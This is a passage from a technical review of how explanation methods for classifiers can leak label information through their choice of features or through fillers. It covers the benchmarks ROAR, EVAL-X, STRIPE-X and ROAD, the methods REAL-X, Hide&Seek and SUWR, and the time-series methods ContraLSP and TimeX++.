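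On real data, the information term must be estimated. Because mutual information is symmetric, Puli and colleagues can measure how much the label helps to predict the selection, rather than the reverse. They train a classifier to predict from the displayed values whether the method selected those features, once with the label as an extra input and once with a blank in its place. The estimate is the average divergence between the two predictions. Another approach is to fill in the hidden features many times with a generative model, run the explanation method on each completed input, and measure how much its selection depends on the label.

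### Dogs and cats

Puli and colleagues also compared the tests on the picture version of the switch, in which a colour on the left determines which of two animal photographs on the right supplies the label. They built one explanation for each kind of encoding. Of the two explanations without encoding, one shows the colour and the relevant photograph, and the other always shows the lower photograph. Higher scores are better in every column.

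| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Encoding by position | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Encoding by prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Encoding by switch | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The results match the theory. Two encoding explanations tie for the best ROAR score, and both also beat the fixed photograph on EVAL-X. A selector trained to maximise EVAL-X while showing a single patch can therefore learn to encode, as REAL-X did on these pictures. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69 and the other two above it.

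The margin for encoding by switch depends on the large weight of 20. Its penalty of 0.46 implies an information term of 0.023 nats, so any weight below about 12 would have left it above the floor. If the networks had recognised every animal perfectly, the term would have been about 0.22 nats and a weight of 2 would have been enough, so the estimate captured only about a tenth of the information present. Puli and colleagues justify the weight of 20 by noting that it separates known encoding explanations from known honest ones, so the clean separation in this table is not independent evidence for that weight.

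### When the shape of the mask gives the answer away

Masks can also distort benchmarks for attribution methods that have no trained selector. Rong and colleagues imagine a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The patch is on the same side as the object was, so a retrained network can infer the side from the patch. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good attribution gets a bad score. In keep-and-retrain, the same leak would raise the score.

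Rong and colleagues trained a small network to tell replaced pixels from original ones, and it made almost no mistakes when the replacement was a constant colour. Their benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the replaced pixels harder to recognise. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, it solves for their values together. This cannot hide the mask completely, because a mask and a picture that both depend on the class always share some information.

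Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. With a constant filler and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, the one that came first in one ranking came last in the other. With the new filler, the correlation rose to 0.61, which suggests that leakage through the mask caused much of the disagreement.

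The new filler also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD uses the original classifier, which cuts the time to evaluate one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Without retraining, the classifier also can't learn a code from the masks. But ROAD is still a removal test, and it misses switches, as ROAR does. In the coin example, replacing the relevant coin with a random toss reduces the original predictor to guessing, whether or not the explanation displays c.

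*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on ImageNet to check for leakage, alongside the standard removal scores. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD works only for images, because its filler relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing the attribution map with a simple filter changes ROAR scores, although smoothing adds no information about the model, and that ROAD does not eliminate this sensitivity.

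Accuracy can also stay high after removal without any leak through the mask. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points to features with strongly negative scores, which count against the predicted class but are still informative. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves these in place, and a retrained network can use them.

### How the tests can fail

A poorly trained EVAL-X predictor can give a high score to a method that encodes the label in its choice of features. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and two further features are pure noise. Suppose the predictor always outputs 1 when it receives only the first noise feature, and 0 when it receives only the second. A method that displays the first noise feature for label 1 and the second for label 0 then gets a perfect score without displaying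 any evidence. Such errors are most likely for subsets that rarely appeared in training, such as single pixels.

STRIPE-X depends on two estimates, and the weight multiplies any error in the second. With a weight of 20, an error of 0.01 nats changes the score by 0.2, which is more than the gap between the encoding explanation and the fixed one in the coin example. A smaller weight would reduce this problem but let more encoding explanations through.

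The information term is also hard to estimate when there are many features. A method that picks 8 features out of 16 can make 12,870 different selections. In a test set of 10,000 records, most of these would occur once or never, so the classifier would have almost nothing to learn from. The experiments by Puli and colleagues involved few selections. Their simulated data had five features, their pictures had four patches, and in an experiment with text they kept only the five most common selections.

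With artificial data, researchers know which features matter because they wrote the rule for the label. But for the same reason, they can test only for codes that somebody has already thought of. A test that detects all three known kinds of encoding in pictures of dogs and cats might miss a code spread across hundreds of pixels in an X-ray.

### What a user can check

The most practical check compares two predictors. One is trained on the method's own explanations and the other on random subsets, with a masking rate that varies from example to example. Both are scored by their average log-probability on the same explanations from held-out data. If both predictors are perfect, their scores are equal exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the coin example, the first predictor scores −0.33 and the second −0.44.

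A weak random-subset predictor would also produce a difference, so it needs checking too. For each of the few selections that the method makes most often, a user can train a small model on only the selected features, using all the records, and compare it with the random-subset predictor. This is a smaller version of the 2,048-model experiment. If the small models do much better, the random-subset predictor needs more training before its scores are meaningful.

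Scoring a simple baseline, such as the best fixed set of features of the same size, is also useful. A method that chooses features for each input but can't beat a fixed set is of little use. If it does beat the fixed set, the improvement may come from encoding, and comparing the two predictors can show whether it does. The floor of −H(y) depends on how common each class is, so it needs to be calculated for each dataset. It is −0.69 for a disease that affects half of patients, but −0.33 for one that affects 10%.

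A user can estimate the information term by testing whether adding the label to the displayed values improves guesses of the selection, then repeating the test with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels contain no information about the selection, so any improvement they seem to give is an estimate of how much of the first result could be noise.

Finally, a user can add an artificial switch to the real data. The switch is a column of random zeros and ones, and the user creates a label that copies one existing yes-or-no column when the switch is 0 and another when it is 1. The user then retrains the explanation method on this label and counts how often it displays the switch. A method that regularly omits the artificial switch will probably omit real ones too.

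## Training and replacement rules that block the code

A predictor can use the choice of features as a code only if it has trained on one selector's choices. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed as an alternative to joint training, therefore trains the predictor and the selector on different masks.

### Two objectives instead of one

REAL-X trains its predictor q in the same way as EVAL-X, on masks that come from coin tosses. The selector has its own objective, which is the average of

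log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · (number of features kept)

where s is a mask drawn from the selector's probabilities and m(x, s) is the input with that mask applied. This second objective adjusts only the selector.

At every training step, the algorithm draws both masks for each example in a batch. It updates the predictor with the coin-toss masks and the selector with its own masks. Suppose the selector began to keep one corner pixel for every picture of a seven. In joint training, the predictor would soon associate the pixel's presence with sevens. In REAL-X, the predictor has received that pixel equally often for every digit, so keeping it doesn't improve the prediction unless its brightness is informative.

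Ordinary gradients can't pass through the selector's all-or-nothing choices, so REAL-X uses an estimator called REBAR, which measures how random masks affect the score and uses a smooth approximation of the masks to cancel much of the noise. The order of training hardly matters. When Jethani and colleagues finished training the predictor before training the selector, the selections' AUROC, as measured by EVAL-X, changed by at most 0.004.

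On MNIST, REAL-X's own predictor classified 93.8% of the digits correctly from the selected pixels, and EVAL-X classified 86.7%. The best joint method reached only 56.9% with EVAL-X. On the chest X-rays, REAL-X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 70.3% with EVAL-X, where the joint methods were close to chance.

The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, because EVAL-X has the same training objective as REAL-X's predictor. That predictor cannot have learned a code, so the seven-point drop on MNIST must have another cause. Most likely, the selector trained against one particular predictor and found masks on which that predictor was right for no good reason, much as Fong and Vedaldi's method found patterns to which a fixed classifier overreacted. Some of those masks stop working with a second predictor because it has different flaws.

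Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations for each of 50 chest X-rays by whether the marked regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The explanations were shown in random order, and ties were allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. BASE-X uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains jointly, so REAL-X probably ranked better than BASE-X because its predictor is trained separately. The radiologists did not know any selector's code, so their ranking is a fair check for explanations that mark irrelevant regions. The ranking does not test whether REAL-X left out something that influenced its choice.

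On the artificial datasets S1 to S3, REAL-X always kept the switch but also kept more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X. On S1, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to handle random masks. REAL-X's lower penalty on S1 (λ = 0.05, compared with 0.2 for INVASE) may also have contributed. In later reruns on the same kind of data, Ellinson and colleagues measured 15% and Oosterhuis and colleagues 42%, so the rate depends heavily on the settings.

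### What coin-toss masks do not prevent

REAL-X's predictor has to handle every subset of the features, and with 100 features there are more than 10³⁰. The coin tosses that pick its training subsets rarely produce the short selections that users want. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X's predictions deteriorated quickly as they raised the penalty, and they suspect that its predictor had trained on too few small subsets. The damage was limited in their test with 100 features, 89 of which were pure noise. REAL-X's F1 score for finding the relevant features was 68 out of 100 on each of the three datasets with a switch, compared with 66, 77 and 70 for their own method.

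A more basic problem is that separate training restrains only the predictor. The selector still processes the whole input, so its choice can depend on features it does not display. Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X to keep one feature in simulated data with a switch, and one patch in the pictures of dogs and cats. In the simulated data, it kept the feature that the switch pointed to and hid the switch for at least 80% of inputs. It did the same for every picture.

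Their coin example, in which an explanation can display only one coin, shows why. Displaying the relevant coin, which is the encoding explanation, scores −0.44 on EVAL-X, while always displaying coin a scores −0.61. The encoding explanation therefore ranks higher under REAL-X's objective, even though REAL-X's predictor cannot read the code.

The same can happen without a hard limit. Adding the switch c to the relevant coin raises the score from −0.44 to −0.33, a gain of about 0.12, so the best selector keeps the switch only if the penalty λ is smaller than this. If λ is above about 0.25, it displays nothing. REAL-X used penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 when it achieved its perfect record on S1 to S3. Those datasets use other formulas, so their threshold is not 0.12, but a user who raises λ to get shorter explanations should expect to lose the switch at some point.

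### How a zero becomes a code

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training and change the fillers instead. Their example is a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales on cold days, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales on warm days. Temperature matters every day, but a selector can replace it with 0 on all warm days and show it on cold ones. A jointly trained predictor will then learn that 0 means "warm", because a real reading of exactly 0 is too rare to cause confusion.

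If a feature affects the label only through the range in which its value falls, a selector can provably hide the feature for some values without making the predictions worse. A selector that always keeps the feature can be changed to hide it whenever the value is in one chosen range, and the predictor can take the filler as a sign that the value was in that range. The predictions stay exactly as good, and the average penalty falls by λ times the probability of the range.

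This theorem holds even when the branches use the same features, whereas Jethani and colleagues' result for decision trees requires each branch to use a different set. For example, if the label is x₁ + x₂ on one branch and x₁ − x₂ on the other, a selector can reveal the branch by showing the switch on only one of them.

A selector can therefore leave out a switch at least as often as the switch's value falls in its most common range. In the artificial datasets, the switch is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a selector can leave it out for 50% of inputs without losing any accuracy. Higher rates are possible, since the selector in the proof for decision trees always leaves the switch out. A trained selector may leave it out less often, because training may fail to find the code.

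In the experiments, INVASE kept the switch for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%, which Ellinson and colleagues regard as close to the bound. The agreement may be partly luck. When they repeated the experiment with correlated features, INVASE's rate was 6% at a correlation of 0.1 and 84% at 0.9. Each of these rates comes from a single run per dataset.

There is better evidence that the switch was INVASE's main weakness. INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on the three datasets. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch by hand wherever it was missing, all three figures rose above 99.7%. Training INVASE on a million examples instead of 10,000 left the original figures almost unchanged, at 90%, 84% and 90%.

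### Random fillers with joint training

Hide&Seek replaces a proportion of every feature with a random value. The altered feature is

z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

where x̂ comes from the same column of a randomly chosen record. A temperature from another day does not stand out as a zero does, so the predictor has no obvious sign that the selector hid the real one. The mask is graded, which lets gradients flow through both networks without an estimator such as REBAR. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

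The sparsity penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, λ_t = (t/T)² · λ_max, so the networks learn to predict accurately before the penalty becomes strong. When the penalty instead grew linearly to the same maximum, the average F1 score over six artificial datasets fell from 97 to 83.

Ellinson and colleagues call these datasets Syn1 to Syn6. Syn1 to Syn3 each use a single formula and have no switch, while Syn4 to Syn6 correspond to S1 to S3. Hide&Seek's median rate of keeping the switch was 100% on each of Syn4 to Syn6. On those three datasets, it found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, and 3% to 4% of its selections were irrelevant.

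Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train on 10,000 records and explain another 10,000, compared with 3 seconds for L2X, 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Hide&Seek was faster than REAL-X and INVASE partly because its networks are smaller, with about 3,000 parameters compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE. INVASE also made 10,000 passes through the data instead of 500.

The graded mask remains a weak point. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unselected, but if that feature is a standard normal switch, the blended value still has the same sign as the original 69% of the time. The explanation would then omit a switch that the predictor can still partly read. The severity depends on how close to 0 or 1 the masks end up.

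Correlated features could also let the predictor detect replacements, because a replaced value may not fit the others, as when a January temperature appears beside July's iced tea sales. Ellinson and colleagues tested for this by giving every pair of features the same correlation, from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek kept the switch for at least 99.4% of inputs at every correlation tested, so its predictor does not seem to have learned to recognise the replacements, though a larger network with more training might.

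They also tested the methods on records of 30,000 credit card customers. They created labels with the same six formulas and used age as the switch. The table gives the F1 scores for finding the relevant features.

| Formula | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 (switch) | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 (switch) | 81 | 74 | 66 |
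| Syn6 (switch) | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek did best on the formulas with a switch, although 28% to 39% of the features it selected there were irrelevant. On Syn2 it found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE made no mistakes. The columns include card bills from consecutive months, which are highly correlated, so Hide&Seek may have selected one bill in place of another. A user could not have detected the problem from accuracy, because Hide&Seek predicted the Syn2 labels better than INVASE did, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.863. The two methods were practically equal at predicting which customers really defaulted.

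INVASE also outperformed Hide&Seek in the 100-feature test on Syn6, with an F1 score of 84 compared with 70. Random fillers clearly help with switches, but they do not make Hide&Seek the better selector in general.

### Testing the guarantee on two bits

Ellinson and colleagues guarantee that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of their method, which uses masks of zeros and ones and replaces the removed features with values drawn from their distribution given the kept features.

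Two independent fair bits are enough to test this. The label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The selector keeps the 1 if the bits differ and the first bit if they are equal, and removes the other. Because the bits are independent, the correct distribution for the removed bit is a fair coin toss whatever the kept bit is.

| Input | Label | Kept bit | Filled input, equally likely |
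|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | first | (0, 0) or (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | second | (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | first | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | first | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |

The last column has eight entries, each with a probability of one eighth. The filled input (0, 0) always has label 0. The input (1, 1) occurs three times, twice with label 1. The other two inputs occur twice each, once with each label. The best predictor is therefore right in 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 of the eight cases, or 62.5%. One bit's value gives no information about whether the bits differ, so a predictor that sees only that bit can be right just 50% of the time. The filled input therefore leaks information, even though the filler follows the recommended distribution exactly.

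The proof assumes that the set of kept features is fixed in advance. For a fixed set, the kept values have their usual distribution, and adding suitable fillers reproduces the distribution of real inputs. But this selector chooses which bit to keep after processing both, and it keeps a 1 whenever either bit is 1. The kept bit is therefore 1 for three of the four inputs, and the filled input is (1, 1) three eighths of the time instead of a quarter.

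Ellinson and colleagues recognise this problem with another filler they tried, Model-X knockoffs. These are artificial copies of the features, built so that swapping any fixed set of features for their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The researchers note that this property fails when the selector chooses the set from the data. The same objection applies to their own guarantee. In practice, knockoffs did about as well as random draws on five of the six datasets and worse on Syn6, where the selector found 89% of the relevant features with knockoffs and 98% with random draws.

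Leakage can raise the predictor's accuracy above 62.5%. A selector that keeps the second bit if it is 1, and otherwise the first, raises it to 75%, the maximum for any one-bit selector here with random fillers. If a fixed marker replaces the removed bit, the maximum is 100%, because the position of the kept bit can reveal the label, as in Karner's product example. Random fillers reduce accuracy to 50% for the selector that reveals the label through position, but joint training could then switch to a selector that still leaks.

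Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition on the selector restores the guarantee. **The probability of each selection must depend only on the values it keeps.** Write S for the selection, x_S for the kept values and x_R for the removed ones. The condition is

p(S | x) = p(S | x_S)

The choice of S then reveals nothing about x_R beyond what x_S reveals. The removed values still have the distribution p(x_R | x_S), so a filler drawn from it is indistinguishable from the real values. The two-bit selector breaks the condition because it keeps a first bit of 0 when the second bit is 0 but not when it is 1.

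Once the selector satisfies the condition, preventing leakage no longer requires the special fillers. A predictor that receives zeros can detect which features the selector removed, but this gives it no information about the label beyond the kept values. If the only concern is leakage about the label, it is enough for the explanation to be non-encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense, as long as the fillers do not depend on the removed values.

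The point also matters for methods that use a single network. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025) train a network to output a class and a set of features that should be sufficient for that class. The network then processes the input again with the other features replaced, and it is trained to give the same class. The replacements can be fixed values, random draws conditioned on the kept values, or values that an adversarial attack picks from a small neighbourhood of the original input.

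None of these options restricts how the network chooses the features, so it could in principle learn a code for its own use. If the replacement values are fixed, the code can be in the positions, and if they are drawn, the two-bit example applies. The adversarial version is also limited as a test of removal because the replaced features stay close to their original values, so the network still receives approximately the same input.

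### Choosing features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues also built a selector, SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), that satisfies the condition by design. Every feature starts hidden. At each step, the selector receives only the features revealed so far and either reveals more or stops. When it stops, the predictor predicts from the revealed features, which are the explanation.

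In the chest pain example, SUWR might reveal troponin first. If it is abnormal, the selector then reveals the heart images, and if it is normal, the chest X-ray. The selector must reveal troponin before using it to choose between the two, so the explanation always includes the feature that determined the choice.

The proof that nothing leaks follows the same steps. The first choice uses no values. Every later choice, including the decision to stop, uses only values that are already revealed, and revealed features stay in the explanation. The probability of the final selection can therefore depend only on the values in it. The ban on reversing a choice is essential because, without it, the selector could reveal troponin, choose the heart images and then drop troponin from the list, which is encoding by switch.

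Joint training is safe under these rules because the selector has no hidden information to pass on. Oosterhuis and colleagues train both networks on sampled sequences of steps. For each sequence, they calculate the prediction loss and the sparsity penalty at every possible stopping point and weight both by the probability of stopping there.

SUWR was tested on the same six artificial datasets. The table shows the results for Syn4. TabNet is a network for tabular data that selects features with attention weights, and the oracle is a predictor that always receives exactly the relevant features.

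| Method | Switch kept (%) | Relevant features found (%) | Irrelevant among selected (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5 | 79.2 | 34.7 | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56 | 91 | 10.2 | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7 | 91.5 | 29.5 | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100 | 99.9 | 41.9 | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100 | 98.0 | 20.0 | 0.810 |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.818 |

SUWR kept the switch feature every time and usually revealed it first. One in five of the features it selected was irrelevant, twice INVASE's rate, but only the oracle predicted better. A predictor given all eleven features had an AUROC of only 0.558, so leaving out noise helps a lot on this dataset.

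Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that the other methods predict worse because leakage gives them more ways to overfit. This is plausible for L2X and INVASE, whose predictors can learn a code that works only on the training data, but less convincing for REAL-X, whose predictor never trains on the selector's masks. REAL-X's low score fits better with Ellinson and colleagues' explanation that training on coin-toss masks prepares a predictor poorly for short selections.

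SUWR also did better than REAL-X on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. For the clothing, the methods selected patches of 3 × 3 pixels. SUWR needed six patches to exceed the accuracy that a concrete autoencoder, which uses the same patches for every picture, reached with ten. On the digits, SUWR was only marginally more accurate than the autoencoder when they selected more than thirty pixels. REAL-X did worse than the autoencoder on both datasets, even though it chooses pixels separately for each picture.

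The order of the steps adds to the explanation, because a reader can see how the prediction changes as each patch of a sandal or boot appears and which patch determined the final class. SUWR classified one image of trousers from two patches, and no other part of the image can have influenced that result.

### Is every gain from hidden values a code?

Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested for leakage directly. They used ten fair bits as input and defined the label as the square of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀. Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, they could calculate the smallest error that a selector can achieve without leakage for any average number of selected features. SUWR did not beat this limit, but L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all did, so their selections must have depended on values they did not display.

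TabNet clearly leaks information. It predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten and two bits are not enough to determine it.

An example with two bits and the label x₁x₂ shows that the case against REAL-X is less damaging than it looks. A selector without leakage can reveal one bit, stop if it is 0, and reveal the other if it is 1. This uses 1.5 bits on average, the minimum for perfect predictions without leakage. A selector with access to both bits can show a single 0 whenever there is one, and both bits only if both are 1, which uses 1.25 bits on average.

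The second selector leaks by Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition. If it shows the first bit when both are 0, showing the second bit reveals that the first is 1. But a single 0 already means the product is 0, so the selection adds no information about the label, and the explanation does not encode. REAL-X could have beaten the limit partly in this way, which would explain how it did so with a predictor that cannot learn a code.

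### What leak-free selection costs

SUWR has to run its selector once per step, whereas L2X, INVASE and REAL-X need only a single run. Revealing a 784-pixel image one pixel at a time could take 784 steps. Revealing patches or several features at once takes fewer steps but makes the explanation coarser.

SUWR also has to choose the first feature before seeing any of the patient's values, so it must start with the same feature for everyone or pick one at random with the same odds for everyone. This matters little when one feature, such as troponin, is a sensible starting point for all patients, but it is a real restriction when different patients have no useful feature in common.

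If a selector must keep exactly one feature and every combination of values can occur, its choice cannot depend on the input under the condition. The probability of keeping feature 1 may depend only on x₁, the probability of keeping feature 2 only on x₂, and so on. These probabilities must add up to 1 for every input. If x₁ changes and the other values stay the same, only the first probability could change, so it must stay constant to keep the sum at 1. The same argument applies to the other features.

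In the three-coin example, no selector that satisfies the condition can beat the score of −0.61 from always displaying a. Only an explanation that chooses the coin using values it does not show can reach the better score of −0.44. Better training therefore could not fix REAL-X's failure with one feature. If a user insists on a single feature for each input, the selection must either ignore the input or depend on hidden values.

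The argument does not hold when some combinations are impossible. Suppose three columns record which of three blood groups a patient has, with a 1 in exactly one of them. A selector can display just the column that contains the 1 without leaking anything, because the 1 already implies that the other two are 0. SUWR cannot reproduce this selection for every patient. It has to reveal one of the columns without knowing its value, and if the value is 0, it cannot remove that column from the explanation afterwards.

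## Keeping generated inputs realistic and close to the original

Several methods for time series use a neural network to generate the replacement values, or the whole altered series, and add terms to the training objective to constrain its output.

### Fillers that should resemble other series

Liu, Zhang and colleagues developed ContraLSP to address the class information they see in blurred and learned fillers. Zeros and averages avoid this problem, but they can give the series a shape that the explained model was not trained on.

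ContraLSP blends original and filler as Extrmask does, and a recurrent network produces the filler from the whole series. In each training batch, the method sorts the fillers into two clusters by similarity. It compares each filler with its nearest neighbours in the same cluster and with random members of the other cluster. The loss for a filler z is

max(0, D_other − D_own − b) + ‖z‖₁

where D_other and D_own are the average distances to the two comparison groups and b is a margin of 1. The last term is Enguehard's penalty on the size of the filler.

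Liu, Zhang and colleagues want each filler to be closer to the other cluster than to its own by at least the margin b, but the printed formula sets a weaker condition. If b is 1, D_other is 3 and D_own is 2, the first term is max(0, 3 − 2 − 1) = 0, even though the filler is still closer to its own cluster. Using zeros as the filler for every series also brings the whole loss to zero. A plus sign before b would match the stated aim.

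The loss compares fillers only with other fillers, not with real series. It doesn't use labels, so the two clusters need not correspond to classes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the contrast too weak.

ContraLSP also has a different kind of mask. Each cell has a gate, which is a learned number μ′ plus random noise ε, cut off at 0 and 1:

m = min(1, max(0, μ′ + ε))

The sparsity penalty adds up each gate's probability of being at least partly open. With a noise level of 0.5, this probability is 50% for μ′ = 0 and 98% for μ′ = 1. A small additional network, the trend function, adjusts the gates to how each variable changes over time. After training, ContraLSP drops the noise.

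Gates that are fully open or fully closed leak less information than graded masks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of the masks over the truly relevant cells, which is zero if every mask value is exactly 0 or 1. ContraLSP's masks had 87% lower entropy than Extrmask's on one artificial dataset and 93% lower on another.

### Where the improvement came from

The table shows precision and recall on those two datasets. In Switch-Feature, a hidden state determines which of three features sets the label at each step. The other is the hidden Markov dataset that Enguehard used to test Extrmask.

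| Method | Switch-Feature: precision | Switch-Feature: recall | Hidden Markov: precision | Hidden Markov: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| ContraLSP | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Without the trend function | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Without either | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

ContraLSP beat Extrmask on both datasets, and Jang and colleagues found a similar advantage in recall on Switch-Feature, 0.851 against 0.745. But removing the contrastive loss lowered recall on Switch-Feature by only 0.01, so most of the improvement over Extrmask probably came from the gates.

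A further experiment suggests that the size penalty prevents copying. Liu, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the whole filler loss, which includes both the contrast and the size penalty. Lowering it from 2 to 0.5 on Switch-Feature cut recall from 0.80 to 0.02, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 on the hidden Markov data cut recall from 0.82 to 0.01. The masks were nearly empty, like the ones Enguehard got with a low filler weight. Removing the contrast alone did almost no harm, so the drop in recall must come mostly from weakening the size penalty.

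ContraLSP's advantage was larger in the earlier test with a known formula and two groups of series, where its recall was 0.94 and Extrmask's was 0.83.

The two methods gave similar results on the hospital records. Replacing ContraLSP's top 20% of cells with averages changed the predicted class for 2.0% of patients, compared with 1.8% for Extrmask's. When the kept cells were left in place and averages filled the rest, the model was still more confident than on the full record, by 1.8 percentage points for ContraLSP and 1.2 for Extrmask.

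### Is a filler from another class uninformative?

If ContraLSP worked as intended, every filler would look like a different class from the original. With two classes, anyone who knew this rule could infer the true class from the filler. The filler would depend on the removed values, which violates the independence condition for fillers. With ten classes, a filler that looked like a random one of the other nine would reveal much less, about 0.15 bits.

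A predictor trained jointly with the fillers could learn to reverse them. ContraLSP explains a fixed model, so a filler from the other class acts as evidence for that class. This has the advantage of making it harder to drop real evidence from the mask, but it also changes what the mask means.

The earlier model adds up six steps. If its input is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and the other class typically has values of −1, replacing step 1 with −1 lowers the sum by 2, whereas replacing it with 0 would lower it by only 1. Replacing step 3 with −1 lowers the sum by 1, even though its original value of 0 added nothing. The mask therefore has to keep all six steps to preserve the sum of 4. It then shows which steps distinguish this series from the other class, which is legitimate to ask but different from asking which steps supplied the sum.

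### The signalling problem

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, start from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping what is relevant to the label. If X′ is the masked series, the objective is to minimise

I(X; X′) − αI(X′; Y)

This is the time-series version of the objective that Huang and colleagues examined for graphs. It tends to reward codes, which Liu, Wang and colleagues call the signalling problem. Their example uses a long series of independent values, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is 1 if the value at a particular step n is positive, and 0 otherwise.

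A good explanation displays step n, whereas a signalling explanation displays any step with the value 1 when the label is 0 and any step with the value −1 when the label is 1. The displayed value always reveals the label, although the step usually has nothing to do with it. This is encoding because the information comes from the choice of step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that the signalling explanation is optimal because it carries only about one bit of information about the series. That figure counts the displayed value but not its position. If the explainer always picks the first suitable step, the position adds about two bits, and displaying step n would be optimal instead, with one bit in total. The example still shows that a signal can get full marks on the term I(X′; Y).

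Liu, Wang and colleagues use label consistency, a remedy similar to that of Huang and colleagues. Their method, TimeX++, replaces I(X′; Y) with a measure of how closely the explained model's prediction on the altered series matches its original prediction. Because the explained model is fixed, it would not learn to infer the label from a −1 at an irrelevant step. An earlier method, TimeX, trains a copy of the explained model on masked series, and Liu, Wang and colleagues warn that such a copy could learn to do this.

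The other term, I(X; X′), has a problem of its own. A single continuous reading can carry infinitely many bits, so the objective may prefer a long list of yes-or-no readings to the one continuous reading that settles the label. TimeX++ therefore uses a penalty on the mask. If π is the probability of keeping a cell, the penalty for that cell is

π log(π/r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − r))

with a target rate r. Both TimeX++ papers describe this as favouring small and nearly certain masks. However, they set r to 0.5 by default for attribution, and at that value the penalty is zero for π = 0.5 and 0.69 for both certain keeping and certain removal. It then favours undecided masks over small ones. At r = 0.1, certain keeping costs 2.30 and certain removal 0.11, so the penalty does favour small masks.

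A continuity penalty adds up the differences between the keep probabilities of neighbouring time steps. It suits evidence that forms one continuous stretch, but may hurt when the evidence is scattered.

### A generator that can see everything

TimeX++ doesn't give the masked series directly to the explained model, because such a series would be out-of-distribution. A second network, the generator, writes a new series from the mask and the complete original:

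X̃ = Ψ(M, X)

Two penalties restrict the generated series. The distribution penalty measures how much the generated series, as a group, differ from real ones. The reference penalty is the average squared distance between the generated series and a reference in which the kept cells have their original values and random noise fills the rest.

In one respect this is looser than Extrmask, because the TimeX++ generator can rewrite every cell, including the kept ones.

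The generator can also bring the signalling problem back. In the example, the mask displays a −1 at some irrelevant step. Because the generator trains alongside the mask network, it can learn that this −1 means label 1 and write a positive value at step n. The explained model then predicts correctly, and label consistency is satisfied. The generator doesn't need the signal, though, because it also receives the original value of step n.

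The distribution penalty doesn't prevent this, because a copy of the input is realistic. Only the reference penalty discourages copying, and it is weak against small changes spread over many cells. In the example of the model that adds up its inputs, if the mask is empty and the noise averages zero, the generator can restore a sum of 4 in a series of six steps by writing 0.67 at every step. This adds 0.44 to the average squared distance. In a series of 360 steps, the length of the heart recordings used to test the method, it can write 0.011 at every step and add only 0.0001.

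*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* documented an earlier case of a hidden signal in generated images. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) later removed such signals from generated microscope images by filtering out high frequencies, which improved the performance of a network trained on those images. A similar filter after the TimeX++ generator would remove fine patterns but would let a smooth copy through.

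### How accurate the masks are

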